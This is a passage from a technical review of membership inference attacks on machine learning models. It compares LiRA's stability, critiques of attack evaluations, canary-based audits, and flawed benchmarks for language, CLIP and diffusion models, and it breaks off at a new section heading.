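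The LiRA team also repeated the whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the anti-overfitting recipe, changing only the random seed. In each run they trained 256 new models and listed every picture that LiRA identified as training data, at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. Two runs typically shared 954 of the 2,142 pictures on either list, and all 12 runs shared 367 of 4,833. The overlap, measured as shared pictures divided by the total, was 45–50% for two runs and 7.6% for twelve.

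The overlap across twelve runs is low partly because each added run can only shrink the set of pictures on every list and grow the set on at least one. A typical list had about 1,550 pictures, and 367 of them, roughly a quarter, appeared on all twelve. Still, a developer who ran the experiment once and protected only the pictures on that list would miss many that another run would have found. Loosening the false-positive rate to 0.1% raised the twelve-run overlap only to 15.2%, and more than a third of the dataset then appeared on at least one list.

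Rankings were steadier. The team ordered all 50,000 pictures by how far apart LiRA's scores were for models trained with and without each one. The complete rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.83, and their lists of the 500 most exposed pictures shared 330 on average. About 90% of the pictures that dropped off such a list were still in the top 6%. LiRA is thus fairly good at finding the most exposed region of a dataset, but poor at determining exactly which pictures belong in it.

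The team cautions that this instability limits what a developer can learn from a single audit, but is much less informative about the danger to a person whose record was used to train a released model. An outsider attacks one finished model, and if that model reveals someone's membership, it doesn't help that person that a retrained version might not have.

### Thirteen attacks against a checklist

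Three of the same four researchers wrote the critical review of the field, so the two works aren't independent. The review also cites the LiRA experiments in support. Jebreel and colleagues judged 13 influential attacks, and the 61 combinations of attack and dataset in the papers that introduced them, against four conditions.

| Condition | Threshold | Met by |
|---|---|---|
| The target isn't overfitted | Accuracy gap of at most 10 points | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
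| The target is competitive | Test accuracy within 5% of the best published result | 12 of the 50 with enough information |
| The attack is reliable | Precision of at least 95% at a base rate of 10% | 16 of 61 |
| The attack is affordable | At most one extra model, and no expensive attack classifier | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four conditions on any dataset. Two attacks on MNIST came closest, each meeting three. One was precise but needed 50 extra models, while the other needed little computation but was imprecise. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice and that developers who add noise for differential privacy may be giving up accuracy for little benefit.

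The review is convincing about the state of the evidence. Many authors attacked models that nobody would deploy, and in 24 of the 61 combinations they didn't report enough to tell whether the target was overfitted. But a combination fails the first two conditions because of the target the experimenters chose, which doesn't show that the attack would fail on a better one. The review counts attacks that nobody has tried on a good model as not effective, although they are untested there.

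*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* fills some of that gap, and one of its models is an awkward case for the review. The Purchase-100 baseline had a training accuracy of 99.7% and a test accuracy of 94.9%, well above the 90% that the review treats as competitive for this dataset. With thresholds from shadow models, online LiRA had a precision of 98.8% at a base rate of 10%, and it identified 0.5% of members, or around 500 shoppers. The attack meets the review's first three conditions and fails only because of the computation it requires.

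The cost condition is the weakest of the four. Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as expensive if it needs two or more extra models, on the grounds that an attacker shouldn't have to spend more than the developer did. But an attacker would weigh the cost against the value of the information, not against what the developer spent. The review itself cites the European data-protection rules, which refer to the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including the cost and time. Training 256 CIFAR-10 shadow models took the LiRA team about 29 hours on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card, which is well within reach of a determined individual. The condition makes much more sense for a very large model, since even one imitation could cost more than almost any attacker could pay.

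The accuracy conditions are too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. A limit on the accuracy gap classifies the CIFAR-10 baseline as not overfitted, despite its loss ratio of 71. The competitiveness rule compares CIFAR-10 models with a large vision transformer that reaches 99.5%, so a model needs about 94.5% to pass. The team's own anti-overfitting model, at 94.1%, would fail. Their transfer-learning model for CIFAR-100, at 83.6%, would fall well short of the required 91.3%, although both were meant to represent careful practice. For Texas hospital records, the benchmark is 57%, the test accuracy of the target model in the original shadow-model paper, so that model passes automatically. Private datasets have no leaderboard, and a hospital may deploy the best model it can get from a few thousand records.

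The precision condition is sound in principle, but an attack can meet it by identifying very few members. One attack passed on a hepatitis dataset with 100% precision after correctly identifying a single member. With only one record flagged, its true precision could be much lower.

### Must the training data cover everyone?

Jebreel and colleagues also set a condition on the data, which comes before the four in the table. They argue that an attacker can be certain of a person's hidden attribute only if the training set is exhaustive, meaning that it covers the whole population. Otherwise, someone outside the training set might share all the details the attacker knows, so the target can plausibly deny being the one in the data. But if the training set is exhaustive, everyone's membership is already known and the attack reveals nothing new. The review calls this the membership paradox and presents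 it as a limit that no better attack could overcome.

The argument is strongest when the attacker knows only a few facts that other people may share, such as age and postcode. It is much weaker when the attacker has the full record, which is the usual assumption in membership inference, because two people are very unlikely to have the same photograph or the same 600 purchase entries.

The other half of the argument assumes that anyone can tell who belongs to the population. A clinic might train a model on every patient it has ever treated for addiction. The data are then exhaustive for that clinic, but an outsider doesn't know who the patients are, and the harm is in learning that someone is one of them. The review concedes most of this, noting that revealing membership in a dataset from a sensitive setting, such as an addiction programme or a mental-health study, can itself violate privacy,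 even when the records contain no sensitive attribute. In those cases, a lack of exhaustiveness shouldn't rule out a threat.

The required certainty is also high, given that the review itself says an attack matters if it substantially shifts what the attacker believes. In the worked example above, a flag raises the attacker's belief from 1% to 17%. That would be poor evidence in court, but an insurer or a blackmailer could still use it to decide whom to investigate. Both works acknowledge that imprecise flags can supply such leads.

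### The case for auditing the most exposed records

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, had already argued that common tests err in the opposite direction, by making models look safer than they are. They mainly argue that an average over a dataset doesn't describe any individual's privacy. Their example is a deliberately absurd defence that protects every record except one, whose membership it reveals. In a test with 25,000 members, an attacker who uses this information identifies one of them, a true-positive rate of 0.004%. Adding more protected records lowers the rate further but doesn't help the person whose membership is revealed.

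Aerni and colleagues recommend measuring the attack's success on the most vulnerable records alone. To keep the computation manageable, the auditor plants canaries, records made to resemble the most vulnerable ones, and measures how often the attack identifies them over many training runs. The auditor should also adapt the attack to the defence, since a defence can look strong only because the attack wasn't designed for it. When they did both for five published defences on CIFAR-10, the leakage was about ten times what the standard evaluation had indicated, and the ranking of the defences changed completely.

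None of the five defences did as well as carefully tuned differentially private training (DP-SGD) with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. That is some evidence against the review's advice to avoid using so little noise. But the comparison covered models with at least 88% accuracy, several points below the 94% to 97% that the better recipes above achieved. Those recipes weren't among the five defences, and nobody has yet audited them with canaries.

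In a typical one of the LiRA team's 12 runs with the anti-overfitting recipe, LiRA caught about 120 of the 50,000 pictures in at least half of the models trained on them, with no false alarm from the 128 models trained without them. The list changed between runs, but 17 pictures were caught at least half the time in all 12. Each of those 17 caused at least one false alarm among the 1,536 models trained without it. If a picture caused only one, a flag on it would be right almost 90% of the time even at a base rate of 1%. By comparison, the average precision for that recipe at that base rate was 66.5%, and 21.6% at the looser threshold.

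## Do attacks agree on which records are exposed?

The pictures that LiRA flagged changed when researchers repeated the whole experiment with a new random seed. The true-positive rate doesn't show whether a different attack would also flag different records, because it measures the share of members an attack catches but doesn't identify them.

Two attacks with the same score can identify different training records because they use different signals. Suppose a classifier was trained on a clear photograph of a ship and a blurred one that most models mistake for a plane. Its loss is 0.001 on the clear photograph and 0.2 on the blurred one, so a strict loss threshold flags only the clear one. Difficulty calibration first subtracts the average loss of comparable models on the same photograph, say 0.001 for the clear one and 2.5 for the blurred one. This leaves 0 and −2.3, so it flags only the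 blurred one.

### Measuring overlap

The Jaccard index measures how similar two lists are by dividing the number of records on both lists by the number on at least one. It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Suppose two attacks each identify 100 of a model's 1,000 members, with 40 in common. Both have a true-positive rate of 10%, but together they identify 160 members, so the index is 40 / 160, or 0.25.

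The index depends heavily on the length of the lists. Two attacks that each caught a random 20% of members would score about 0.11, and two that each caught a random 0.5% would score about 0.0025. Some of the disagreement at strict false-positive rates is therefore a result of short lists. Lists of very different lengths also score low, even if the longer one includes every record on the shorter one.

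### Seven attacks, run repeatedly

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, compared seven attacks. Five are the loss threshold, the shadow-model classifier of Shokri and colleagues, difficulty calibration, Attack-R and LiRA. The sixth, the augmentation attack, uses only the labels the target model predicts for altered copies of a record. The seventh, the loss-trajectory attack, trains a copy of the target model and tracks how the record's loss changes as the copy learns.

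The team used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 (a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures), the Purchase dataset and Texas hospital records. They trained four kinds of image network and a simpler network for the tabular data. Each target had 15,000 members and 15,000 non-members, and the attacker had 30,000 other records. For the main results, they ran each attack six times against the same target and changed only the random seed, so any disagreement came from the attacker's randomness.

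For every attack except the loss threshold, the records flagged by two runs of the same attack had an average Jaccard index below 0.4 at a 10% false-positive rate. The loss threshold involves no randomness, so it always flags the same records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that two LiRA runs overlapped by about half at a much stricter false-positive limit, but each run's list pooled flags from many target models.

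For most attacks, fewer than 50 of the 15,000 members were caught in all runs at a false-positive rate of 1%, and fewer than 10 at 0.1%. At 1%, counting a member as caught if any run flagged it gave about five times as many members as a single run for the three attacks that did best on this measure, but it also produced more false alarms.

Different attacks also caught different members. Wang and colleagues compared the members that each attack caught on CIFAR-10, again at a 10% false-positive rate. When they counted members caught in at least one of an attack's six runs, most pairs of attacks had an overlap score below 0.4. When they counted only members caught in all six runs, most pairs scored below 0.1. LiRA and Attack-R, which shared their shadow models, overlapped more than most pairs, while the loss threshold overlapped little with any other attack.

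At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, half the pairs of attacks had an overlap score below 0.004 for members caught in every run, and the highest score was 0.08. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that different attacks are most confident about almost entirely different members. The evidence is thin because the lists of caught members were so short. Two lists of eight members with one in common would score only 0.07.

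### Where the disagreement comes from

Giving the shadow models different starting parameters changed the agreement between runs by at most 0.05. How the attacker shuffled and divided the data mattered more. Using more shadow models helped only slightly.

Some attacks also train a classifier to make the final decision. When the researchers reused the same shadow models and let only this classifier vary, agreement rose by 8% to 12%. They conclude that the classifier is the smaller source of disagreement, but it seems to be the larger one, since most of the disagreement remained when only the classifier varied.

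Agreement was highest on CIFAR-100, where the targets were badly overfitted and more members stood out clearly. Some attacks agreed even more on extreme records. The team gave 300 CIFAR-10 training pictures wrong labels and reran the attacks at the same 10% false-positive rate. Two runs of difficulty calibration then had a Jaccard index above 0.9, and the members caught by LiRA and by difficulty calibration overlapped by 0.97. Both attacks caught nearly all the mislabelled pictures. The shadow-model classifier and the augmentation attack did worse on these pictures than on ordinary ones because their classifiers had not been trained on similar examples. So attacks that adjust for difficulty can agree on the most exposed records while disagreeing about the rest.

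### What combining attacks gains

If attacks catch different members, running several should catch more. Wang and colleagues combined six runs each of LiRA, Attack-R, difficulty calibration and loss trajectory. Their stability ensemble flags a record if all six runs of at least one attack flag it, and their majority ensemble flags it if at least four do. The table shows the share of members caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

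| Data | Best single attack | Stability ensemble | Majority ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.2% | 28.0% | 20.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Texas hospital records | 7.8% | 16.5% | 0.3% |
| Purchase records | 1.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |

The stability ensemble was better on every dataset, though barely on CINIC-10. The majority ensemble did worse than the best single attack on both tabular datasets of personal records. Its Texas results may be a copying error, because they are identical to those printed for a different ensemble on CIFAR-10.

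An ensemble need not take much more computation than its most demanding attack. LiRA and Attack-R can use the same 20 shadow models, and together they identified about twice as many members as either did alone. On CIFAR-10, running all four attacks three times worked as well as running them six times, and reduced the computing time from about 58 hours to 28 on a data-centre GPU.

These figures apply to audits, because the researchers set every run's threshold using the true membership labels. An outsider would have to estimate the thresholds for up to 24 runs. One unexplained result is also a reason for caution about the size of the gains. When the attacker's data came from CIFAR-10 and the target's from ImageNet, each attack alone had an AUC of about 0.50, the same as guessing, but the ensembles reached 0.78 to 0.80. Combining such attacks can help only if the records they flag overlap differently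 for members and non-members, and the experiment doesn't show why they would.

### Scoring individual records

Song and Mittal had already tried to measure risk record by record with a privacy risk score, which estimates the probability that a record is a member, given the target model's output on it. They train a shadow model and compare the modified entropy of members and non-members in each class. If 30% of the members in a class and 10% of the non-members fall in the same narrow range of modified entropy as the suspect record, the score is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. This assumes that half of the candidate records are members. If only 1% were, the same evidence would give a probability of about 3%.

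When the researchers grouped shopping records by score and counted the actual members in each group, the scores typically differed from the true share of members by only 0.05 to 0.09 on three models. The outputs of a trained attack classifier, read as probabilities, were off by about 0.25.

Adversarial regularisation, which trains a model to mislead an attack classifier, lowered the best attack's accuracy on the shopping model from about 67% to 59.5%, but it raised some members' scores. No member scored above 0.8 without the defence, but 0.2% of members, around 40 shoppers, scored at least 0.9 with it. An attacker who flagged records with such scores would have been right 83% of the time.

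Two records in the same class with the same modified entropy get the same score, however hard each one is to classify, so the score is less specific to individual records than it sounds. On the hospital data, the correlation between a class's average score and its generalisation gap was 0.94.

In *On the Vulnerability of Data Points Under Multiple Membership Inference Attacks*, Conti, Li and Picek (2025) looked for records that many attacks expose. They took 40,000 records each from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Purchase-100, divided them at random 20 or 40 times, and ran 77 attacks on each resulting target model. The attacks don't include LiRA, and many of them are similar. Sixty feed one of 15 sets of features to one of four kinds of classifier, 16 compare a single measure with a threshold, and the last flags every correctly classified record as a training member.

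Conti and colleagues calculated the share of the 77 attacks that flagged each record as a member, averaged over the targets trained on it. This share was above 0.6 for about 45% of records. Those records may not be exposed, though, because an attack that labels every easy picture a member will flag such pictures whether or not they are members. The researchers also calculated how often the attacks correctly labeled each record a non-member. An exposed record should score high on both measures, but the records that scored highest on one were mostly different from those that scored highest on the other.

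Researchers compared their lists of the 400 most vulnerable records with lists from older methods, including the privacy risk score. At most 10 records matched, while two random lists of 400 from 40,000 would share about four. They concluded that the older methods don't work when there are many attacks and targets. The low overlap may also be because their member rate favours easy records, while some older methods look for unusual ones.

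Even a count over 77 attacks didn't produce a stable list of exposed records. When only the target models were retrained, 236 of the 400 records stayed on the Purchase-100 list, 68 on the CIFAR-10 list and 50 on the MNIST list.

### Averages that hid the worst case

Aerni and colleagues measured how much the risk to individual pictures can differ from the average. They used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models, each trained on a random half of the pictures, so they could calculate LiRA's true-positive and false-positive rates for each picture. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate was about 4% in the standard evaluation but 99.9% for the most exposed picture. The most exposed pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land.

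Few auditors can train 20,000 models. The 500 most exposed pictures, tested as a group, gave a rate of only 63%, because the risk drops quickly after the first few. Aerni and colleagues found that using 500 pictures with random wrong labels as canaries came close to the worst case with only 64 models.

They then tested five defences, four of them published as privacy defences and one, self-supervised learning, that researchers had only informally assumed to protect privacy:

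- HAMP scrambles the model's confidence values but keeps the order of the labels.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains several models on parts of the data, then trains a final model to copy, for each record, only the models that hadn't seen it.
- DFKD trains the final model on synthetic pictures.
- Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels. The table gives results for two versions, MoCo and SimCLR.

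The researchers adapted the attack or the canaries where a defence required it. For example, the attack on HAMP used only predicted labels. For SELENA, they gave each mislabelled canary a correctly labelled copy that might also be in the training data, because models trained on only one of the two copies can leak the wrong label. The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

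| Model | Test accuracy | Ordinary pictures, standard LiRA | Canaries, adapted evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| DFKD | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
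| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |

The underestimate ranges from a factor of 7 for SimCLR to more than 50 for DFKD. DFKD looked like the safest of the five defences but turned out to be the second worst. The two columns differ in both the attack and the records. For HAMP, the adapted attack alone nearly tripled the rate on ordinary pictures, and the canaries account for the rest of the increase.

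Earlier papers compared their defences with DP-SGD models that were below 80% accuracy. The tuned DP-SGD models in the table have an ε in the thousands or higher. At about 88% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five on canaries. DP-SGD has a clear advantage up to about 91% accuracy. Beyond that, SELENA was more accurate than the most accurate DP-SGD model and exposed a smaller share of canaries. But SELENA's share was limited to about half, because a canary was exposed only if its copy was also in the training data. When the copy was always included, the attack was nearly perfect.

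Later studies have only partly followed this advice. Wang and colleagues discuss it and include mislabelled canaries in a side experiment, but their main tables average over ordinary records. Conti and colleagues measure individual records without fixing a false-positive rate. The 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues still reports averages over the test set. Tobaben and colleagues followed individual pictures and found that the worst-case risk falls much more slowly than the average risk as the dataset grows.

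### What one negative result is worth

If one run of one attack doesn't flag a record, that is only weak evidence that the record is safe. If an attack detects a certain member in half of its runs, five independent runs will all miss that member only about 3% of the time. More runs won't help if the attack uses the wrong signal for that record, but a different attack might. A comparison that keeps only the attack with the highest true-positive rate may therefore discard one that detects members the top attack misses.

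Running more attacks also makes a single flag weaker evidence that a record was in the training data. With 24 runs at a false-positive rate of 0.1% each, up to 2.4% of non-members could receive at least one flag. To measure the risk to one record, a developer has to train models with and without it and count the flags in each group, which takes thousands of models at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Testing with canaries takes far fewer models, but it measures how badly a training method can expose an unusual record, so a patient can't use the result to learn whether their own record is safe.

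## Do membership attacks work on language models and other large pretrained models?

When the target is a small image classifier, researchers can plant canaries or train thousands of models with and without a record. Both are usually too expensive with a pretrained model, which a developer trains on a huge general collection of data, mostly from the web, and others then adapt to their own tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. Researchers usually attack a pretrained model that someone else built, and many developers keep the training data secret. To test an attack, researchers first have to find some records that were in the training data and some comparable ones that weren't.

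Most researchers collect members and non-members after the model has been trained. WikiMIA, a common test set for language models, takes its members from Wikipedia event pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written from 2023 on. A model trained between those dates has probably seen the older pages and can't have seen the newer ones, so the labels are reliable. But the two groups cover different events, so an attacker can often guess the label from the text alone.

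Even an attack that only measures the model's loss can benefit from the difference in dates. A model trained in 2020 will predict text about 2023 poorly because the names and events are new to it. The newer pages would therefore tend to have a higher loss than the older ones, even if the model had trained on neither. A loss threshold would separate the two groups fairly well, and the result would look like successful membership inference.

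### Guessing membership without the model

A simple way to check a test set is to run a blind baseline, a method that guesses membership without using the target model. On a sound test set, the baseline should do no better than chance. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, ran three deliberately crude baselines on eight published test sets.

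- Date detection extracts every date in a text and flags the text as a member if the latest date falls before a cut-off.
- Word counting trains a simple classifier on 80% of the labelled texts to learn which words are more common among members, then tests it on the other 20%.
- Rare-word selection looks for short sequences of up to five words or characters that appear in many more members than non-members, and flags any text containing one.

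For each dataset, the table compares the best published attack, which could query a trained model, with the best blind baseline. The preprints are research papers from one large public archive.

| Members / non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA: Wikipedia before 2017 / from 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA: books GPT-3 had memorised / books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
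| Wikipedia up to early 2020 / after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Preprints before July 2020 / from August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| All preprints before March 2023 / March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Preprints from February 2023 / March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI: captioned web pictures / similar pictures with translated captions | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
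| Project Gutenberg books added before / after February 2019 | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the clues are obvious, such as dates. On WikiMIA, date detection alone caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, more than the best published attack. For the preprints, the baseline searched each paper's source file for the years of the works it cited. Papers that cited nothing from 2022 or later were almost certainly old, and flagging them caught 10.6% of members with no false positives.

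Other clues remained after careful attempts to remove them. The papers in the February-against-March set were only a month apart, but those from March 2023 were still about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month. LAION-MI's creators translated the non-members' foreign captions into English and kept only pictures whose captions were hard to tell apart on average. Their translation program never produced certain characters, such as a non-breaking space, so a caption containing one came from a member. The Gutenberg books all date from 1850 to 1910, but at some point the site changed the ending of a link in each book's preface from .htm to .html. When Das and colleagues ignored the formatting and used only the books' text, their baseline still identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

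Das and colleagues conclude that these test sets provide no information about what the models leak, and they describe the published attacks as performing worse than chance. The conclusion is fair, but the description slightly overstates the result. In three of the eight rows, the blind baseline leads by less than a point, which is effectively a tie. The word-based baselines also learned from labelled members, which an outsider wouldn't have, so the comparison is uneven. The test sets are still unsuitable, because a test that anyone can pass without the model can't measure leakage from it. But the result doesn't settle whether the models leak, and finding out requires a better test.

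Other researchers reached the same diagnosis at about the same time. Duan and colleagues (2024), whose work Das and colleagues describe, identified the gap in dates in WikiMIA and found that some attacks failed without it. They built the two 2020 sets in the table to show that attacks on language models improve as the gap in dates widens. Meeus and colleagues (2024) created the February-against-March set to correct a larger gap in their own earlier work. On that set, their best attack caught only 2.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

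### Comparing text from before and after a checkpoint

Publishing training data along with a separate validation set does not always solve this problem, because developers may process the two sets differently. The Pile, a large public mixture of English text, is split into training and validation parts. The Pythia research models were trained on it, but for some of them the developers first removed duplicate texts from the training part only, which made the two parts different again.

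Duan and colleagues tried to repair this by deleting from the validation set any text that overlapped heavily with the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* why the repair introduces a new bias. If the original collection holds two copies of a rare document and both land in the training part, the developer deletes one. If both land in the validation part, both survive, because the researcher compares validation texts only with training texts. Repeated documents are therefore more common among non-members. Meeus and colleagues found that a word-counting baseline had an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of the repaired sets.

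CheckMIABench avoids the problem by using the order of training. A developer normally removes duplicates from the whole collection, cuts it into fixed-length pieces, shuffles them and trains the model on them in the shuffled order, saving copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way. For a checkpoint saved partway through the first pass, the pieces the model has already seen are members and the rest are non-members. Only the shuffle decided which group a piece fell into, so it assigns membership at random, as the coin flip does in the membership game.

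For Pythia, Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint at step 97,000, over 95% of the way through the first pass. Members came from the steps before it and non-members from the roughly 1,500 steps after it. They did the same for OLMo 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model trained on a collection of 2 trillion tokens. They ran blind baselines to check the sets. The best of several classifiers, using four ways of representing the text, had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, which is chance level.

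They tested six attacks. Three are described above: the loss threshold, the loss divided by the text's zlib-compressed size, and Min-K%, which uses only the least likely tokens. Min-K%++ refines Min-K%. MoPe adds random noise to the model's parameters and measures how the loss changes, so it needs white-box access. ReCaLL puts another passage in front of the suspect text and measures how the text's loss changes. The table gives the AUC for the smallest and largest Pythia models and for OLMo.

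| Attack | Pythia 70M | Pythia 2.8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| zlib | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Min-K% | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.504 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.496 | 0.489 | 0.490 |
| MoPe | 0.487 | 0.493 | not run |
| ReCaLL | 0.490 | 0.498 | 0.521 |

No attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any of the five Pythia sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The highest AUC in the benchmark was ReCaLL's 0.521 on OLMo, which is also within the range of chance given its standard error of 0.013.

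At a 1% false-positive rate, the best result was MoPe's on the smallest Pythia model, where it identified 2.5% of members, or 25 of 1,000. Guessing would identify about 10. A count of 25 or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such tests, but the benchmark contains 35 of them. On the largest Pythia model, MoPe identified only 0.6% of members.

With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the benchmark can rule out a strong average signal but could easily miss an AUC of 0.52. It can also miss a signal that appears in only one kind of text. For example, Duan and colleagues found earlier that attacks could still do well on the computer code in the Pile. Newer attacks may also do better. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes CAMIA, an attack designed for text generators that the browser company says nearly doubles the detection accuracy of earlier methods. CheckMIABench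 does not include it.

The method is also limited in practice because it needs public data, saved checkpoints and the exact order of training. Developers of popular open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen don't release all three.

### Image-text models

CLIP models turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and learn to give a picture and its caption similar lists. The simplest membership attack guesses that a picture-caption pair was in the training data if its two lists are unusually similar. *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models* (2023) reported more than 75% accuracy for this attack and proposed stronger ones.

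Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, first repeated that kind of test, with members from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million picture-caption pairs from the web, and non-members from three other collections. Gomez then built a matched test along the lines Das and colleagues had recommended. Its members and non-members both came from DataComp, a shuffled web collection, and had gone through the same processing. Gomez held back 26 blocks of pairs and trained a new CLIP model on 400 million of the others. The new model performed as well as earlier CLIP models of that size. The table gives the AUC in both tests for models of the same design.

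| Attack | Mismatched sources | Matched sources |
|---|---|---|
| Blind baseline (words in the caption) | 98.4% | 50.1% |
| Similarity threshold | 75.9% | 51.1% |
| Similarity over altered copies of the picture | 79.0% | 51.3% |
| Classifier trained on presumed members | 93.5% | 50.1% |
| Similarity averaged with parts of the model switched off | 98.3% | 52.6% |
| Loss and gradient (Gomez's own attack) | 88.8% | 53.5% |

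In the mismatched test, the words in the captions alone identified members almost perfectly. In the matched test, the published attacks fell to about 51%. Gomez's own attack, which measures the pair's loss and how strongly that loss would push on the model's internal representations, kept a small advantage and identified 1.75% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Gomez calls it the only attack that remained better than chance. But the margin of error on its AUC was 0.6 points, and with a similar margin, the 52.6% in the row above would also be better than chance.

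Gomez argues that the collapse follows from the amount of data.

1. Suppose that in each pass through the data (each epoch), the developer averages the corrections suggested by all N pairs and adjusts the model once. Any one pair supplies 1/N of the adjustment, and the size of its suggestion has an upper limit.
2. Over T passes, the pair's total push on the parameters is therefore at most a constant times T/N.
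3. A pair's similarity can change only so fast as the parameters move, so the extra similarity that training gives a member is also at most a constant times T/N.

The signal should therefore be proportional to epochs divided by dataset size. To test this, Gomez trained three models for 32 epochs each, on 4 million, 40 million and 400 million pairs. The average gap in similarity between members and non-members was almost exactly inversely proportional to dataset size, and the similarity attack's AUC fell from 94.1% to 62.5% to 51.1% as the dataset grew.

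The measurements are more convincing than the proof. The proof's first step gets its 1/N by assuming a single adjustment per pass through the data, but real training adjusts the model after each small batch, in this case 8,192 pairs. Each pair therefore supplies 1/8,192 of one adjustment per pass, whether the collection holds 4 million pairs or 400 million, so the proof doesn't directly explain why the gap shrank. A likelier reason is that with more data, each pair's effect is followed by many more adjustments based on other pairs, which can erase it.

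The conversion from the gap to the AUC is also only partly accurate. Gomez assumes that similarities follow bell curves of equal width for members and non-members. The AUC was 62.5% at 40 million pairs. Under this assumption, a gap one-tenth as large gives 51.3% at 400 million pairs, very close to the measured 51.1%. A gap ten times as large gives 99.9% at 4 million pairs, but the measured AUC was 94.1%.

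The law also covers only attacks that apply a single threshold to the overall similarity. The noise in these attacks comes from differences between easy and hard pairs, which don't shrink as the data grow. In Tobaben and colleagues' analysis of LiRA, both the signal and the noise shrink, so the attack's advantage falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. An attack that adjusts for each record's difficulty could therefore weaken more slowly than the ones Gomez tested.

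### Image generators

A diffusion model learns to generate pictures by learning to remove random noise that has been added to training pictures. Its loss on a picture measures how badly it removes the noise, and most membership attacks on diffusion models use that loss. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, found two faults in the tests of these attacks. Some experimenters trained the target model for hundreds of passes over a small collection, and others took members and non-members from different collections.

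Their benchmark, CopyMark, repeats two of these older set-ups and adds three with widely used kinds of models trained on each picture about once. It also fixes each attack's threshold on one sample of 5,000 pictures, half of them members, and tests it on another. The table gives the AUC of three loss-based attacks, SecMI, PIA and PFAMI. The last column gives the shares of members and non-members in the second sample that a blind baseline flagged. This baseline is an image classifier trained to separate the two groups without the target model.

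| Target model and test pictures | SecMI | PIA | PFAMI | Blind: members / non-members flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generator, 500 passes; two collections of faces | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 99% / 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5; LAION against everyday photographs | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 90% / 12% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5; LAION against multilingual LAION | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 46% / 39% |
| CommonCanvas; openly licensed pictures against everyday photographs | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 88% / 16% |
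| Kohaku; comic pictures from one collection | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 42% / 31% |

The loss-based attacks did little better than guessing in all three realistic set-ups. Liang and You suggest that a single training pass lowers a picture's loss very little, and that the random noise added when measuring the loss can change the measurement by more than that.

The realistic sets aren't as clean as Liang and You intended. They call the difference between the two groups in the CommonCanvas set minor, yet the blind classifier separated the groups with about 86% balanced accuracy. Even on the comics, which came from a single collection, it flagged 42% of members and 31% of non-members, a gap too large to be chance with 2,500 pictures in each group. The third set uses the same source as LAION-MI, whose translated captions hint at which group a picture belongs to. These flaws should, if anything, have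 made the attacks look better, so the failure of the loss-based attacks is still convincing.

The flaws matter more for two other attacks in the benchmark, which train a classifier on the target's gradients, the numbers that show how training on a picture would change the model. In the third set-up, one of them flagged 70% of members and 27% of non-members on fresh pictures, a balanced accuracy of about 72%, compared with 53% for the blind classifier. Liang and You count these attacks as failures because of the many false alarms, and they are failures for someone who needs reliable evidence about one picture. But the 19-point lead over the blind classifier could be real leakage. It could also come from the captions, if the researchers used them to compute the gradients. The comparison would then be unfair, because the blind classifier saw only the pictures.

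### Models that handle several kinds of input

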